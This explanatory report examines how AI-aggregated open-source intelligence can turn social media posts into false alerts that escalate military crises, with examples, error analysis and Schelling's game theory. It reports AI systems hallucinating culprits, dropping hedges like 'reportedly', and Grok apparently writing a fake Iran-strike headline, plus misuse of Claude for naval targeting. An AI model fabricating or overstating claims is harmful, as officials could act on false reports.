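# AI-aggregated open-source intelligence and the risk of escalation from false reports

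## What open-source intelligence is and how it reaches officials in a crisis

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence that analysts draw from material anyone can see or buy, such as social media posts, news stories, commercial satellite images, and the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Governments have long read one another's newspapers, but software now does much of the reading. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, traced one early use of text-writing AI to 2019, when a contractor for US agencies used it to summarise evidence about Chinese fentanyl traffickers. By 2026 armed forces and private firms in several countries were running software that scans public material and turns it into alerts or intelligence products. Such software can give a government early warning of an attack, but it can also put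 a mistaken or planted story in front of people who command armed forces when they have little time to check it.

An aggregator is software that gathers many public items, groups those about the same event and issues an alert. An alert is one kind of event report, a short statement that something happened, with the place, the time and sometimes the culprit, for a reader who may act on it. Dataminr (2024), a New York company that sells alerts to governments, printed some real ones in a brochure. In one, stamped 15:55 Eastern time on 31 March 2023, the company told subscribers that a large tornado had done extensive structural damage in Little Rock, Arkansas. The only attribution was "Local Source via Social Media". A reader can tell from that label that somebody nearby posted something, but not who it was or whether anyone else had seen the same thing.

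A false report is an event report that is materially wrong, whether because a witness or the AI made an error or because somebody planted the story. The worry in an international crisis is escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first. A false report can weaken crisis stability if it leads a government to believe that its opponent is about to attack, because that government may then see an advantage in striking first.

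### From a post to a decision

In a hypothetical standoff between two states, a small detachment of US Marines is at the harbour of a port city. At two in the morning, a fuel tank blows up by accident. A dockworker hears two bangs and posts "explosions near the port", but neither he nor anyone who reads the post knows what caused them.

The platform that carries the post could remove it or attach a warning, but has little reason to, because the post is sincere and true as far as it goes. The dockworker could also delete it himself. Either would have to act within minutes to get ahead of the alerts. The US Air Force, which buys alerts for the whole Defense Department, asked bidders for a service that "evaluates content to detect emerging events as they are developing" and sends alerts in near real time (Department of Defense, *HAF/A2 Publicly Available Information (PAI) Alerting Services*,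 2026).

An aggregator then picks up the post along with others like it, some from people who heard the same bangs and some from people who are only repeating the dockworker. The vendor can stop a weak report by setting the software to require more evidence before it sends an alert, and the customer can do so by narrowing the areas and topics on which it wants alerts. But both make those choices in advance, and in a fully automatic service nobody assesses individual alerts. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* reports that AI agents in Dataminr's newest product look for "corroborating data" as an event unfolds. A customer may therefore receive the first alert before the software has found anything to support it.

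The alert goes to a watch officer, one of the staff who monitor incoming information day and night. At the White House, representatives of the armed services and the intelligence agencies work 12-hour shifts on a watch floor, following video streams, social media and intelligence reports, according to God's World News' *To the Situation Room!* Their job is to notice things and pass them on. The CIA's *Inside White House Situation* says the staff "does not perform intelligence analysis". A watch officer can still hold an item back, or call someone near the port to ask what they can see.

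When a U.S. Marine Corps unit learns of an event that matters at the national level, its watch officer has 15 minutes to make a voice report to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's round-the-clock command post. The unit has an hour to send a written message. Both limits are set by a Marine Corps order, according to the Semper Admin Portal's unofficial summary, *Operations Event Incident Reporting*. The order itself sets a limit of 20 minutes when units rehearse the procedure. A parallel U.S. Air Force rule tells command posts to report each event "promptly and as accurately as possible", which leaves the officer on duty to settle any conflict between speed and accuracy.

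"Aware" is hard to apply here, because such rules were written for units reporting what happens to them or around them. The Marines can see smoke beyond the cranes, and an alert on their screen mentions explosions. The watch officer and the commander must judge, before the 15 minutes run out, whether that makes the Marines aware of an attack, an accident or a rumour.

The analyst is the person best equipped to stop a false report. She can look for the earliest post, compare the videos and ask whether any radar or satellite picked up a launch. But her work is also the slowest part of the process, and no reporting rule gives her a fixed period in which to do it. Jared Martin, a former senior intelligence analyst, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026) that the traditional intelligence cycle takes days or weeks, compared with hours or even minutes in a war like the one in Ukraine.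 The CIA has used software to alert analysts to possible developments outside working hours, Bajak reported, but for secrecy the alerts could include only that there was something they should come in and look at. If the analyst is at home at two in the morning, the voice report may have gone to the Pentagon by the time she reaches her desk, and she will then have to try to correct it.

The next step is a formatted report. The commander decides whether the event meets the national threshold, and the operations staff draft the written message within the hour. A hurried drafter may shorten "social media users report explosions, cause unknown" to "explosions have struck the port", and the next reader cannot tell that the claim rests on the same handful of posts. A standard format can also make a claim seem more reliable than it is. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN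 Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a case in which a chatbot's mistake about the cargo of a Chinese ship circulated inside the US military as an ordinary-looking intelligence report.

The last person in the chain is the commander or minister who can order a response. That person can wait, demand a second source or call the other government. The time available depends mostly on how soon they expect the next attack, and a report of explosions at a port tends to make them expect it sooner.

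### Routes that skip the analyst

The dockworker's post can also reach the minister without any of these people handling it. A television producer may see it and run a banner about reported explosions, which can then appear on the television in the minister's outer office. An aide may see a screenshot and forward it to a group chat, where it appears under the aide's name instead of a stranger's. Some websites plot ship and aircraft signals, or reported incidents, on a public map, and anyone on the minister's staff can open one and draw conclusions from the icons. Nobody on these routes has a duty to check the story before passing it on, and no rule sets a minimum delay.

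Information from the side routes also enters the main one. According to the CIA account, the White House watch teams use newswires, among other materials, for their summaries. A minister may therefore hear of the explosions from a broadcaster, then again from an official summary, and take the second report as confirmation of the first.

Open-source material reaches a leader most directly through the leader's own phone. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, President Trump said he had seen a video of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in flames. According to Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (2026), he called his generals to ask about it ("Looks like it's on fire"), and they told him the video was fake. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) reports that he called it his "first glimpse of AI" and of what Iran had done with it. False footage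 of the same carrier had been circulating since 1 March, and PolitiFact (2026) had rated the claim false, but neither account of his remarks identifies the clip he saw.

One phone call ended the matter, which is somewhat reassuring, but the circumstances were favorable. The ship was American, so the generals knew its condition, and the president asked before he did anything else. If the video had shown another country's ship burning, his generals might have needed hours to find out whether it was real.

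### Who runs these systems

The US military is the largest known customer for commercial alerts. In 2026 the Pentagon awarded Dataminr a five-year, $318 million contract covering every command and up to three million licensed users, according to the company's chief executive, Ted Bailey, in Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* (2026). NATO is Dataminr's second-largest customer. The alliance was about to connect the service to its Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that links different command-and-control systems, so that public reports would appear alongside information from military sensors. Dataminr says its users include more than 100 US agencies and over 20 other governments.

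Outsiders learn how well such services perform largely from the people who sell them. Bailey told Breaking Defense that his platform alerted users to the first strikes on Iran at 1:12 a.m. on 28 February 2026, three minutes before the time US Central Command later gave for the start of the operation. If he is right, customers received a report that a war had begun before any government had confirmed it. That is impressive, but it also means a watch officer would have had nothing official to check the alert against. Bailey gave no figure for alerts that turned out to be wrong.

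Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do some of the analysts' work as well. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using the model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations when the strikes on Iran began, according to sources for The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The president had just ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the administration allowed six months for the change, and the Pentagon had already reached deals with OpenAI and xAI for classified work. By 2024, Bajak reported, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies already had a CIA tool named Osiris, which writes annotated summaries of open-source material and answers follow-up questions. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing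 to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing the agencies to buy AI faster.

Chinese companies sell a similar service aimed at American forces. MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to count planes at US bases and follow carrier groups from satellite images and ship and aircraft signals. Before the war with Iran, images it posted showed US aircraft massing at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. The firm holds a certificate required of suppliers to the Chinese military, but much of what it finds goes straight onto social media, where any government's aggregator can pick it up. A second Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, posted what it called a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then later deleted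 it. US officials and former analysts doubted that the firm could intercept such traffic. Other specialists suspected the whole sector of overselling its abilities, since the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president had surprised Beijing. In a case like the dockworker's, though, a firm that exaggerates is at least as troublesome as an accurate one, because its claims spread whether or not they are true.

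Smaller operators can now build their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user with links to Iran who wrote a program, with Claude's help, to collect public information and use it to identify and track US naval positions. The user compiled the results into targeting handbooks, which also included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, ready-made queries for commercial satellite images and a list of public websites that revealed naval movements. Anthropic banned the account and alerted the authorities. It did not name the actor or the ships (Schuler, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how good the tracking was or whether an Iranian commander ever relied on it.

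Another case from Anthropic more closely resembles an aggregator for ministers. A China-based operation, which the company judged with medium confidence to be a government contractor, fed Claude 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day and had it write briefings for officials. It instructed Claude to score each item for political sensitivity and to reword criticism of China in approved vocabulary. The briefings covered dissidents and foreign media, not missile strikes, but an official who read nothing else would have seen only foreign news that had been reworded to suit the government.

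### Why governments want them

Officials most often cite the volume of data as their reason for using AI to process open-source intelligence. Dataminr's *Delivering Information and Decision Advantage in the Defense Sector* (2026) reports that the company takes in 43 terabytes of public data a day, far more than any staff could read. William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote that analysts need models that can "digest mammoth amounts of open-source and clandestinely acquired information" (quoted in Bajak). Martin, writing in Small Wars Journal, complains that "there is not enough manpower" and wants software to screen the flow and send people only the cases that pass a preset threshold of relevance. That would spare analysts a great deal of drudgery, but they would rarely see what the software had discarded.

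Speed matters most to units that may come under attack. An earlier Pentagon contract with Dataminr described the purpose of its breaking-news alerts as "force protection and first response", according to Defense Daily. A base commander who learns of a gunman or a drone attack ten minutes sooner can close the gates, and a false alarm causes little more than a brief disruption. The new contract adds "indications and warnings on global events", according to DefenseScoop, and a false alarm of that kind can do much more harm. The Department of Defense also emphasized speed in its tender, which set a 72-hour monitoring period in April 2026 for one part of the scoring. An amendment refers to an evaluation of timeliness.

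The third attraction is coverage. No state has sensors everywhere, and a satellite may not be overhead when a port catches fire, but people at the port have phones. "[A]nyone with a social media account or smartphone is a sensor and collector," Martin writes in Small Wars Journal. Dataminr told Breaking Defense that its software handles 150 languages, which few watch floors could match with human readers. But where a government has no sensors of its own, it also has the least means of checking what strangers post. The CIA's first chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told Bajak that the agency's analysts must be able "to mark out with absolute certainty where the information comes from", a standard that the attribution "Local Source via Social Media" falls far short of.

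## How software turns posts into an event report, and where errors enter

An aggregator takes several steps before "explosions near the port" appears on a watch officer's screen. It finds a dockworker's post, keeps it as relevant, sets aside copies of it and groups it with other posts about the same bangs. It also extracts a place and a time, scores the group's credibility, writes a one-line summary and compares the result with a threshold for sending an alert. This design is older than the language models that now do parts of the work. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) surveyed systems for disaster agencies that already filtered, classified, grouped and summarised Twitter messages.

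*Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail one such system, which the Reuters news agency built to find breaking stories on Twitter. In one week of August 2017, the system took in about 12 million posts a day. Filters cut those to 2.6 million, from which the software formed 16,261 groups a day and marked 6,695 of them as possible news. Reuters also sent financial clients a disaster-only feed of about 101 headlines a day, which no journalist checked first.

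### What the software collects and keeps

Someone has to choose which posts an aggregator collects. Tracer took a random 1% of public tweets and another 1% that matched 376 keywords or came from 4,993 accounts that journalists had listed. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that looks for signs of cyberattacks on four social platforms, adds new keywords as trends change. This helps it find threats nobody had listed in advance, but if a rumour started to trend, the system would presumably collect more posts about that too.

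Collection also brings in far more posts from people who weren't there than from witnesses. *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering* (Zubiaga, 2018) cites work that found fewer than 5% of the people posting about the Occupy Wall Street protests were there. Most of the posts collected with the dockworker's will likewise come from people who have only read about the bangs.

A relevance filter then removes advertisements, spam and chatter. Reuters tuned its filter to avoid losing real events, and accepted that some noise would get through. Anyone who builds a warning system has the same incentive, because customers will forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed attack. The typical error at this step is to keep something that resembles an attack but isn't one. *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026) reports that people passed off video game footage as missile strikes in the first days of the 2026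 war with Iran. A filter that looks for explosions would keep such a clip, because the clip does show an explosion.

Old footage is harder to catch. Tracer treated anything more than 12 hours old as stale. It checked for phrases such as "yesterday" or "in 1945", and it compared each new event with those it had already reported. Neither test is likely to catch a genuine video of a five-year-old explosion reposted with the words "happening now". Chopra also found recycled images circulating during the Iran war.

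### Copies and groups

Many news stories can describe the same event, and software that doesn't group them will count each story as a separate event. In 2014 the website FiveThirtyEight mapped kidnappings in Nigeria with data from GDELT, a database that codes news reports by machine. The analyst E.M. Simpson objected, in posts quoted by OpenNews, that the 649 "kidnappings" in the data were news stories about kidnappings. FiveThirtyEight conceded the point in a correction, which *Mapping Kidnappings in Nigeria (Updated)* (Durusau, 2014) reproduces. A government that made this error in a crisis would mistake a single strike for a barrage.

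Software that merges reports too readily makes the opposite error. It may treat two strikes on the same port an hour apart as duplicates and drop the second. It can also wrongly group articles A, B and C because A resembles B and B resembles C, even though A and C describe different events. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), which reconstructs the history of violence in Colombia from news reports, avoids this by merging articles only when every article in a group matches every other. It then keeps the article with the most information, giving location details double weight. That rule is sensible for a historical dataset, but in a crisis the most detailed article may be invented.

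Software that groups posts by event usually adds each new post to an existing group if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new group, according to Zubiaga. Tracer announced an event as soon as three similar posts had formed a group that matched no earlier one. This low threshold made it fast, but its groups could contain retweets, so the dockworker and two people repeating him might have been enough to trigger an announcement.

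A group can also mix true and false posts. Liu and colleagues found that fake stories about the 2016 US election were sometimes grouped with real ones on the same subject. A credible newspaper's post may then make a false post seem credible because the two use similar words. *Using semantic clustering to support situation awareness on Twitter* (Kingston, Nurse and colleagues, 2018) proposed separating conflicting versions of an event by sorting posts into "world views", each a set of posts consistent with one another. An analyst looking at the port would then see an accident story and an attack story side by side, if the alert had room for both.

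### Place, time and actor

The software next has to extract the details of the event from the posts. Kingston and colleagues reduced each post to a subject, a verb and an object, so that "The FAA issued a flight restriction" becomes "FAA, issued, restriction". These triples are easy to compare but have no place to record doubt, so such software could reduce "a tanker captain thinks the navy shelled the port" to "navy, shelled, port".

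Place names are a well-known source of error. Tracer used the poster's profile and other details of the event to tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Tripoli is worse for a naval crisis, because Libya and Lebanon each have a port city of that name. Software can't rely on a post's location tag either. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* that these tags are often missing or wrong, and that a user may be far from the disaster. The usual error with time is to treat the time of the post as the time of the event.

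Errors in the actor field, which records who was responsible, are the most likely to do damage. If the posts name nobody, a language model asked to fill in the field may enter the most likely suspect. This would be a hallucination, a statement by an AI model that its sources do not support.

### Scoring credibility

To estimate whether a new story was true, Tracer tried to find its origin by following retweets and links back or searching for the earliest mention, then looked at who was behind it. Once a story had spread, the software also examined the reactions. It counted posts such as "this is a hoax" against the story and posts such as "just confirmed" for it, and accepted the more credible side. In the first minutes of a crisis there are few reactions, and someone who posts "just confirmed" may only have seen the story a second time.

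Some later systems left this step out. Belcastro and colleagues used an older type of language model to label disaster posts by topic, emotion, type of damage and place, then had ChatGPT write separate reports for the police, the press, firefighters and others. Experts and automated tools rated these reports higher than those ChatGPT wrote from the raw posts. But the system gave a post labelled as infrastructure damage the same weight whether it came from an engineer or from someone posting a hoax.

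In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) identify the design by Belcastro and colleagues as one that treats all classified posts as equally plausible, and aim to fix this. Their system uses a language model to give each post a plausibility score from 1 to 5, based on how well the claim fits what is known about the event from other sources, and the model's confidence rating for that score, from 0 to 100.

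The outside knowledge comes from PAGER, a US Geological Survey service that quickly estimates the effects of earthquakes. The model receives the post, its time and place, the strength of the shaking there, the expected damage and the number of people exposed. A claim that a solid building has collapsed in a town that barely shook should get a low plausibility score, perhaps with high confidence. The system runs the model three times, with a different degree of randomness each time, and averages the results. It then sorts the posts into four groups, using cutoffs of 3 for plausibility and 50 for confidence, and writes a report on each group. Responders might use the plausible, high-confidence group for briefings and send someone to check the plausible, low-confidence one.

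Douglas and colleagues tried this on six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, using Gemma-2-9b, a small model from Google. They drew on a collection of more than 200,000 posts, and their published counts by earthquake add up to about 28,700. To find out whether the scores distinguished between posts at all, they calculated the entropy of the plausibility scores:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of posts with score k. H is zero if every post gets the same score, as the older designs in effect assume, and 2.32 bits if all five scores are equally common. H ranged from 0.89 bits for Haiti in 2021 to 1.82 for Napa, California, in 2014, so the model did not score all posts alike.

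Entropy cannot show that the program separated the posts correctly, because random scores would come close to the maximum. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test factual accuracy, and they did not tune the cut-off points. The confidence scores bunched at 100, as is common with language models, which makes them less useful. Sorting the posts also affected the finished reports unevenly. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the Fukushima report built from implausible, high-confidence posts scored 0.65 for similarity to the other reports, compared with 0.87 for a report built from all the posts. For Chile the figures were 0.91 and 0.88, so the sorting changed very little there.

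The word "confidence" is easy to misread as the certainty of the person posting, when it means the model's certainty about its own score. Even the designers, Douglas and colleagues, describe the implausible, high-confidence group in their discussion as claims that people "confidently expressed". A tired watch officer is likely to make the same mistake.

The larger difficulty is applying the method to attacks instead of earthquakes. PAGER is a useful check because seismometers measure shaking independently of what people post. No comparable public data exist for an explosion in a harbour. Douglas and colleagues warn that without outside data, plausibility scores may depend on wording alone. Even with such data, a true report can look wrong. When an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, a single high-rise collapsed in distant Bangkok while the rest of the city suffered little structural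 damage. A system working from regional estimates might have marked a report of the collapse as implausible.

In a military crisis the opposite error is more worrying, because a false report of an expected attack will look plausible. On 4 April 2024 the platform X promoted the false headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", which its own chatbot, Grok, had apparently written. Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) noted that Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week, so retaliation seemed likely. A system that scores claims by how well they fit the circumstances would probably have accepted this one.

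### The summary

Tracer used an existing post as its headline. It chose the post closest to the average wording of the group and marked down informal language, including the words "I" and "you". It would therefore tend to choose "Explosions at port" over "I heard two bangs, no idea what it was", even though the second came from someone closer. But copying a whole post preserved any doubt in the original. One Tracer headline from September 2016 began "Awaiting verification" and mentioned "a reported explosion" at a SpaceX site in Florida.

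When a language model rewrites a post, it can easily drop a word like "reportedly". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite scientific findings and radiology notes, then compared how certain each version sounded. Up to 75% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise it than to lower it. Two models did worst when writing in newspaper style, which is roughly the style of an alert. Repeated paraphrasing increased the distortion in the radiology notes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

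These were not crisis posts, and people exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which the media made about 30% of scientific findings sound more certain. But an event report may go through several rewrites within minutes without any reader having seen the original.

Software that follows an event for hours also has to keep short notes, and hedges are easy to cut. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) gave models batches of notes to compress, including claims marked as doubtful. When Haiku had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it stored 28% of these claims as plain fact if the doubt was in brackets, and 11% if it was on its own labelled line, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". The labels helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, as they usually do in a crisis. In an earlier study by Kwon, 7% of stored notes drawn from business email lost the signs that they were hearsay,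 compared with 55% of those drawn from conversational hearsay, which is much closer to the dockworker's post.

### The alert rule

The last step compares a group's scores with a threshold to decide whether to send an alert. Even very accurate software will send mostly false alerts if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a service forms 100,000 event groups a day, which is plausible given that Tracer formed 16,000 from 2% of Twitter. Ten of the groups describe real attacks. The software catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

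- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The customer receives about 110 alerts a day, or one every 13 minutes. Only about one in eleven is true, and on a day with no attacks, none would be. Catching the 1% of attacks the software misses would hardly change the share of true alerts, but cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about half.

Such a service may still be worth having. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alert, checking 110 takes about nine hours, which a watch floor with several people on shift can manage. But the figures are a reason not to send alerts straight to a minister, or to any system that acts on them automatically. They are also based on alerts arriving evenly through the day, whereas in a crisis alerts come in bursts.

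The vendor could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more attacks. It could also send doubtful items with a label. Monitor the Situation, a free website that uses AI to map world events, did this in March 2026 with a pin for "unconfirmed reports" of a drone strike on Dubai, according to Oman Observer's *AI war dashboards give users a God's eye view* (2026). More than 3,200 people were on the site at the time.

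### Three reports or one

Another way to reduce false alerts is to require several reports of the same event. This works well if the reports are independent, but hardly at all if they aren't. In circular reporting, reports that look independent all come from one original source.

Suppose that before any report arrives, the odds that an attack has taken place are 1 to 1,000, and that each report is ten times as likely to appear if the attack is real as if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by ten.

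- Three independent reports: 1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1/1, a probability of 50%
- Three copies of one report: 1/1,000 × 10 = 1/100, a probability of about 1%

The second and third copies add no evidence, because they would exist whether or not the first report was true. Software that counted them as independent reports would put the chance of an attack at 50% instead of the correct 1%.

Whether posts are independent evidence also depends on the question. Three people at the harbour who each heard the bangs are independent witnesses to a noise. But their posts do not help to distinguish an attack from an accident, because an accident with a fuel tank would have produced the same three posts. If an aggregator counts them as three reports of an attack, checking for copied posts will not reveal the error.

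The software must trace copies to their origin. Tracer could follow a retweet or a link, but someone who sees a screenshot in a private chat and describes it in her own words leaves neither. Translation makes the connection even harder to find. A record of where each item came from would help, if it stayed attached as the item was shared.

Aggregators can also collect one another's output. The creator of World Monitor, another public dashboard, told AFP that it had drawn 4.4 million visits by March 2026 (Philstar, 2026). If a visitor posts what its map shows, another company's software may collect that post and count it as new evidence. A government that subscribes to two alert services could then receive the same rumour from both.

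### Planted reports

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone may also plant a false item where an opponent's analysts or software will find it. Soviet theorists called the general idea "reflexive control". The mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre and others developed it in the early 1960s. It means giving an opponent premises that lead him, by his own reasoning, to the decision you want. It goes further than ordinary propaganda because the deceiver has to work out what the opponent reads and how he reasons. A deceiver who knows that a rival studies local news sites, for example, can falsify what appears there.

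Open sources are well suited to planting false reports. Posting costs almost nothing and is easy to deny. A stranger also seems independent of any government, so analysts may check his post less carefully than they would a paid informant's report. Software that applies the same rules to every post is easier to predict than a group of analysts with different habits. Automation also removes the colleague who might say that a story seems wrong.

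A false report can seem credible when hackers plant it on a real outlet's site. In September 2019, during a multinational exercise in Ukraine's Lviv region, hackers broke into a municipal news site and posted a story that a Polish soldier had shot a Ukrainian one. They added a fake screenshot from the police website. The editors and the police denied the story within hours, but by then several national news outlets had repeated it. A system that scored sources by reputation would have rated the hacked site as genuine because it belonged to a real local newsroom.

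Simply repeating a false claim can also produce a false event report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 719* attributes Grok's Tel Aviv headline to users who had flooded X with fake news. If so, Grok reported an event because many posts repeated the same falsehood, as a bad aggregator would.

Aggregators also have some advantages against planted claims. They compare more sources than any person could, and duplicate-removal software is good at spotting bursts of identical posts. Language models make duplicates harder to detect because they can word the same claim in many ways. It is hard to say how often planted claims have changed a government's decision, because the records that would show it are mostly secret.

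Too much suspicion can also do harm. When Russian officials announced a retreat from Kherson in November 2022, Ukrainian military experts worried that it might be a trap, or a bluff meant to make them fear a trap and slow down. Ukrainian forces took the city without a fight.

### Errors that better models reduce and errors they inherit

Some of these mistakes occur because the model misreads a post. A stronger model is more likely to use a mention of the Lebanese army to place a post about Tripoli in Lebanon rather than Libya, and less likely to add a culprit the post doesn't name. Other mistakes are already in the posts, and even a model that reads them perfectly will pass them on.

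| Step | Typical error | What a better model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Bystanders outnumber witnesses | Little, if the witnesses do not post |
| Relevance filtering | Game or old footage passes for a new attack | Recognise known clips, but not new staged ones |
| Removal of duplicates | One strike counts as several, or two as one | Much, when the wording gives it away |
| Grouping by event | True and false stories share a group | Much, if the accounts conflict |
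| Place, time and actor | The wrong Tripoli, or an invented culprit | Much |
| Credibility scoring | A false report fits expectations | Little without outside data |
| Summary | "Reportedly" disappears | Much, though prompts alone do not cure it |
| Alert rule | False alerts outnumber true ones | Reduce them, but real attacks stay rare |

The amount of false material has grown while the models have improved. After the strikes on Iran began in February 2026, social media filled with fake footage and with satellite images that purported to show damage to American military sites, according to Brookings. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* reports that even official accounts now openly share false content. This undermines any score based on who posted the material. Posts by open-source specialists can also be unreliable. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025) analysed such tweets about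 the war in Ukraine, and a preliminary check rated around 9% of them untrustworthy.

AI tools meant to catch fakes make mistakes in both directions. Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College writes in Small Wars Journal's *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (2025) that some AI platforms identified fake content as real during the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, and that detection tools can flag real photographs as fake. People also mistake real photographs for fakes. In an article for EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, Factnameh's fact-checkers recalled finding authentic photographs that other users were calling fake after explosions hit Tehran in June 2025. Some users said that one of these, a photograph of a corpse in the rubble, came from Syria. An aggregator that counted those objections as evidence would have rated a true report as less credible.

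## The theory: how a false report could escalate a crisis, and what could stop it

A false report can't start a war unless somebody acts on it. As the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." The article was about the fear that a seagull or a meteor on a radar screen might set off a nuclear exchange. Schelling argued that leaders who would rather have peace might still decide to attack because they expect the other side to attack first.

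### Why striking first can look safer

Schelling set out the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

To apply this to two states, Schelling gave each outcome a value. Peace is worth 1 to each state, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A state that strikes while the other waits gets h, and its victim gets −h. Schelling set h at 0.5 in his first example. The table below uses 0.9, so a successful surprise attack leaves the attacker almost as well off as peace would, and the victim very badly off.

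| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.9, B gets 0.9 |
| A strikes | A gets 0.9, B gets −0.9 | Both get 0 |

Peace is the best result for both, so neither has a reason to attack if each trusts the other. Now suppose A's leaders think there is a probability p that B will attack whatever A does. On average they can expect:

- If A waits: (1 − p) × 1 − p × h
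- If A strikes: (1 − p) × h

Striking is the better choice when p is greater than 1 − h, which here is 10%.

Early in the crisis, A estimates p at 1%. Waiting is then worth 0.98 and striking 0.89, so A waits. Then A's software makes the error described earlier and counts three copies of one post as three witnesses. This raises A's estimate of p to 50%, although B has done nothing. Waiting is now worth 0.05 and striking 0.45, so striking becomes A's better option.

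The false report can lead B to attack even though B's leaders know it is false. If they see A's bombers disperse, or read a leak about what A believes, they can work out that A now has a reason to strike. Once they think an attack by A is more than 10% likely, striking becomes the better choice for B too.

In this model, both states wait if p stays below 1 − h for both, and both attack if it rises above that for either one. Schelling asked whether fear would build up gradually, with each side's worry adding to the other's, and here it does not. A false report that raised p from 1% to 9% would change nothing. A long run of harmless false reports is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the model predicts no visible effect until one of them raises p above 1 − h.

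The gradual build-up returns if people shoot because they are nervous, since each can see that the other is frightened. Schelling found that it also returns if calculating states rely on imperfect warning systems. A state must decide how much evidence it needs before treating a dot on a radar screen as a bomber rather than a seagull. Requiring less evidence catches more real attacks but raises the chance of attacking by mistake. A state that grows more afraid will tend to require less, which gives its opponent good reason to be more afraid too. Both would be safer if both required more, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping a promise to do so, because the standard exists mainly in commanders' instructions to their staff. An aggregator's alert threshold is just as hard for an opponent to see.

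Schelling also expressed the rule as a ratio, in which attacking makes sense if the odds of being attacked exceed the harm from attacking wrongly divided by the harm from wrongly holding back. The same reasoning covers smaller steps. Closing a base's gates does little harm if the report is false, so a commander can reasonably do it based on one post. Dispersing bombers by mistake does more harm, and B can see it. B's own software may pick up the flights and issue an alert, and B may then put its missile crews on standby. A now has real evidence that B is preparing for war, which seems to confirm the original report. A confirmation threshold is the amount and kind of corroboration a report needs before it can support a given action. A government that sets one therefore has to consider what the opponent will see as well as the harm a mistake would do.

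Schelling's main remedy was to make waiting safe. If both sides' weapons can survive a surprise attack, in submarines or hardened silos for example, h falls. At h = 0.3, a state would have to think an attack 70% likely before striking. It could then spend an hour checking a report, and an opponent who knew this would have less reason to fear a hasty decision. He also recommended that governments stay in contact. If one knows that an explosion was an accident, it can tell its opponent that it knows, so the opponent doesn't have to guess. Standing down afterwards is difficult because the side that does so first is briefly the easier target, so Schelling wanted governments to think in advance about a schedule both could accept.

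A third party could exploit the same fears. In a footnote, Schelling cited Arthur Lee Burns's work on "catalytic war", in which a mischievous outsider provokes two states into fighting each other through an act whose author is unclear. Planting a false report is much cheaper than setting off a bomb. An article on catalytic nuclear war from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that complex information, automated command systems and disinformation could reinforce one another in a crisis.

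### Misperception, signals and noise

States in Schelling's basic model know h and can see each other's p. Real leaders have to guess both, and the political scientist Robert Jervis spent much of his career studying their mistakes in doing so. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) says that both overestimates and underestimates of an opponent's hostility have led to war. Jervis found it hard to see how the errors behind earlier wars could cause a nuclear one, because leaders know how destructive it would be. He made an exception for the last stage of a deep conflict, when leaders may think war inevitable (in Schelling's terms, p is close to 1) and see striking first as the only way to limit the damage.

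Jervis also thought that states go to war more often from fear of what will happen if they don't than from hope of gain. If he was right, a false report of a coming attack is more dangerous than a false report that the enemy is weak.

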